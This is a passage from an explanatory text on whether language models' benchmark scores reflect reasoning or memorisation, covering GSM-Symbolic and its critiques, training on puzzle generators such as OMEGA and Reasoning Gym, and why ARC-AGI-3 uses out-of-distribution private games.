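Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple wanted to check models' high scores on GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 grade-school maths questions. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps to the answer. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that was meant to be irrelevant, such as a remark in a question about counting kiwis that five of them were a bit smaller than average. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

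| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models lost a few points on the plain variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions may have leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesise that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The plain variants are weak evidence for this broader hypothesis, because leakage alone could explain the drop and GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, lost only 0.1 points.

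Even the small drops are disputed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that several of the study's findings were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They think a solver who truly understood a question would also get it right with different names in it, so any variation in results between versions is a bad sign.

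Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. After accounting for 50 variants of one question providing much less information than 50 separate questions, they found a significant change for only eight models. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

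Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the ranges slightly because conditions such as whole-number answers excluded many values, and they believed the models could handle the arithmetic. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, half of the remaining significant cases were no longer significant. A drop that isn't significant can still be real, especially with only 100 templates. But the new questions were also slightly harder, so the drop didn't measure memorisation alone.

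The much larger drops from irrelevant clauses have also not held up well. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated that test in March with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the post used 945 new ones with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose extra clause might reasonably change the answer, such as a second price for the same item. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

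The rerun used so few questions that it could have missed a drop of several points, and the filter may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. The rerun is still decent evidence that ambiguous wording caused much of the original effect. For example, someone told that five kiwis were small might reasonably think those five should be left out.

### New seeds from the same puzzle generator

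Puzzle generators can train models as well as test them. The generator makes a puzzle from a seed, the model answers it, and a checker rewards the model if the answer is right. Researchers then test the model on puzzles generated from other seeds, just as they generate new levels for CoinRun.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used generators of maths problems and logic puzzles with adjustable difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems from difficulty levels 1 and 2, then tested it on new problems from those levels and on harder ones.

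In Zebra Logic, a type of logic puzzle, the model started at 30% accuracy. Training raised this by 61 points on new puzzles from the training levels and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the model started below 15% and gained 31 points on new problems from the training levels, but only 8 on harder ones. Training would have looked clearly successful in both domains if the model had been tested only on fresh draws from the training levels, but the gains carried over to harder problems much better in logic than in geometry.

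The gains can also disappear within a few levels. In a task that involved finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%, even when training covered levels 1 to 4.

Failure on harder problems doesn't prove that a model has learned only a template. Sun and colleagues looked at wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, to problems about the rank of a matrix, which a fixed procedure can always solve. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of the model's working to below 40%, and guesses made up a larger share. The calculations it did carry out became more accurate. So at least part of the problem was that the model stopped calculating, rather than that it didn't know how.

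### Puzzles from other generators

Stojanovski and colleagues held out whole generators. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on several kinds of puzzle from one category and tested it on another kind from the same category. In a second experiment, they tested models on different categories from those used in training. The table gives some of the results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
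|---|---|---|---|
| other algebra puzzles | an unseen kind of algebra puzzle | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| other arithmetic puzzles | an unseen kind of arithmetic puzzle | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| other games | an unseen kind of game | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| algorithmic puzzles | algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| algorithmic puzzles | geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| algebra | ARC puzzles (inferring a rule from coloured grids) | 6.5% | 4.2% |
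| logic | games | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The 29-point gain in algebra is much stronger evidence of a shared skill than a high score on new algorithmic puzzles would be, because this training contained no algebra puzzles from which the model could have learned a template. But the model had certainly seen algebra before, and the training may have made it better at using what it already knew. The training also rewarded the model for formatting its answers correctly, which may explain some of the gain if the checker had been rejecting correct answers in the wrong format.

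Training on the library's maths puzzles had a mixed effect on performance on ordinary maths tests. The same model's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K, a gain within the margin of error.

### New combinations and new methods

OMEGA also includes two harder kinds of test. One trains the model on two skills separately, then tests it on problems that require both. The other uses problems that resemble the training problems, but the method from training no longer works or takes far too long.

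One training problem for the second kind asks how many five-letter words can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. The model can solve it by going through the cases. The test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of A, B and C. Counting all 3ⁿ words and subtracting the three that use only one letter is much easier than going through the cases, and gives 3ⁿ − 3.

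The table shows how training changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in some of the tests.

| What is new in the test | Problems | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| details only | Zebra Logic | +61 points |
| details only | geometry | +31 points |
| higher difficulty | Zebra Logic | +53 points |
| higher difficulty | geometry | +8 points |
| combination of skills | common divisors with polynomial roots | 0 |
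| combination of skills | the best result | +15 points |
| method | the best result | +10 points |
| method | matrix rank | −30 points |

Training on the separate skills worked well, in one case raising accuracy on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 points from 13%. But accuracy on most combinations of skills rose by 6 points or less, and it was often zero on problems that needed a new method. One combination gained 10 points, but the gain came from simple cases that the old method could still solve. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training fits the model to patterns within each skill without making the skill flexible.

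That may be right, but some of the combinations require more than the two skills. In one example, the model is trained to find common divisors of whole numbers and real roots of polynomials. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found the real roots of both polynomials would get 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, with no root in common. It would need to factorise further or be able to divide one polynomial by another, so its failure isn't purely a failure to combine the two skills.

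The "new" methods are also new only relative to those 1,000 training problems. On matrix rank, the model scored 70% on the new-method problems before the training, probably because its earlier training had covered something similar. Practising the ordinary method then lowered that score. These results come from short training runs on a small model, so they are weak evidence of what larger models can learn. But they show how much the result depends on the test, since the same kind of training produced gains of 61 points, 8 points and zero.

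### Why ARC-AGI-3 has different private games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) turns the argument from location into a rule for building a benchmark. The benchmark is a collection of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

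The foundation deliberately made the private games out-of-distribution, rather than drawing them afresh from whatever produced the public ones. They are harder and have a wider range of rules, which overlap little with those of the public games. The foundation treats the public games as a demonstration of the format and never reports scores for them on its official leaderboard.

The foundation made this change because it believes that models had been trained on close matches for the private test puzzles in both earlier versions, which used coloured grids, whether or not anybody intended it. Keeping the test sets private prevented models from copying answers, but a developer could still ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the ones that worked. After millions of rounds, the training puzzles would cover the space so densely that a private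 puzzle from the same distribution would closely resemble some of them.

The published evidence supports only part of the claim. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt gave no colours and didn't mention ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material. It doesn't show that the model had trained on millions of invented puzzles, because it could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles, which had been available for years.

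The foundation also has a practical test for whether two games are different enough. If one program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. Variants of the kiwi question would fail, because a program that solves one solves them all. The test is crude, but it measures what the solutions have in common, which matters more here than how different the questions look.

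The private games are both harder and less familiar than the public ones, so a drop in score from public to private games doesn't show how much is due to difficulty and how much to unfamiliarity. The foundation did check that people can solve the private games. It had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely on first contact.

### When outsiders don't know the training distribution

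For the arm, a researcher can calculate how often a test goal repeats a training goal, how far it is from the nearest training goal, and whether the generator could have produced it. These calculations require knowing the training tasks or their distribution. Companies rarely publish the training data of their commercial language models, so outsiders usually can't do any of these calculations for those models.

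Even a complete list of training documents might not show whether a new puzzle is in the support of a model's training distribution, because some training questions come from programs. *TRON* (2026) describes 520 generators of visual puzzles that produce new training examples on demand and adjust their difficulty as the model improves. It lists Reasoning Gym among several earlier collections that serve the same purpose for text. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes training on generated problems before broader language training as an established approach. An outsider would also need to know which generators the company used and with what settings.

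Suppose a commercial model solves 90% of new Reasoning Gym puzzles. We can't tell from the score whether it trained on the same generators. If it did, the puzzles are fresh draws from its training distribution, and it may have learned a template for each kind. If it never trained on anything like them, the score is impressive evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and some scored close to the maximum. But two of the models it used, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol, came out after the games became public, so they may have seen the games in training. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, which made it harder for a model to recall what it knew about a game. They note that a model could still recognise a game by its appearance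 or by how it responds to moves, and they limit their conclusions to the public games.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by writing questions after a model's release and keeping them private. The model can't have trained on those questions, but it may have trained on thousands of others solved with the same formula.
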